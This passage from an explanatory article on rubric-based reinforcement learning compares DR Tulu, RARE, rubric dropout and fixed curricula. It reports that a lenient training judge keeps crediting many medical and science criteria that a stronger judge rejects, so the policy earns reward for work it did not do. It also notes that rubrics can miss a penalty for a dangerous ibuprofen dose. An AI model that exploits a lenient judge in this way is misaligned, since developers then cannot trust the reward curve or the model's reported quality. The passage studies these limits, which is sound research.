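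Shao and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples from GPT-5, then trained it with these rubrics on about 9,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from about 54% to 65.6%. The gain is measured from the fine-tuned model, so it reflects all of the reinforcement learning, not just the changes to the rubric. In RARE's experiments, the adapted version of DR Tulu's method scored lower than a fixed rubric, but the task was writing scripts, which doesn't involve the search for evidence that is central to DR Tulu's design.

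### What a changing rubric can't fix

Scores from different rubrics aren't comparable. In RARE, replacing a criterion lowered the average score on it from 1 to 0.82 for the same scripts. This doesn't disturb GRPO, but a developer can no longer read progress from the reward curve. To track progress, the developer needs to log scores on a fixed rubric and use a better judge than the one used in training. In the medical dropout experiment, the training judge's full-rubric score was about 98% late in training, with or without dropout, while the stronger judge's score was well below its peak.

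In their survey of rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues suggest keeping general criteria such as factuality and safety fixed while the detailed ones change. *EvoRubric* (2026) similarly keeps a base rubric fixed and checks new criteria before using them. Chen, Han and colleagues also point out that nobody has a formal way to tell a real improvement in a rubric from a change that merely fits the current policy.

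The judge's errors can also affect new criteria. A judge that accepts any mention of kidneys as a kidney warning will probably make the same kind of error on a new criterion about dosage. In the dropout experiments, changing the subset of criteria left most of the wrong credit in place. At step 600, the training judge still credited 37.9% of medical criteria and 34.7% of science criteria that the stronger judge rejected, compared with 41.5% and 43.4% without dropout.

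Using random subsets of a rubric can't add a missing criterion, such as a penalty for the dangerous dose in the ibuprofen example. The curriculum has the same limit, because its developers choose all 13 criteria in advance. Methods that write new criteria during training can add the missing one, but only if the writer notices the fault. If every answer recommends the same wrong dose, comparing the answers won't reveal the error, and Rezaei and colleagues told o3-mini not to draw on its own knowledge. DR Tulu's criterion writer is more likely to catch the error if the policy has retrieved a document with the correct dose, because the writer is also given the retrieved documents.
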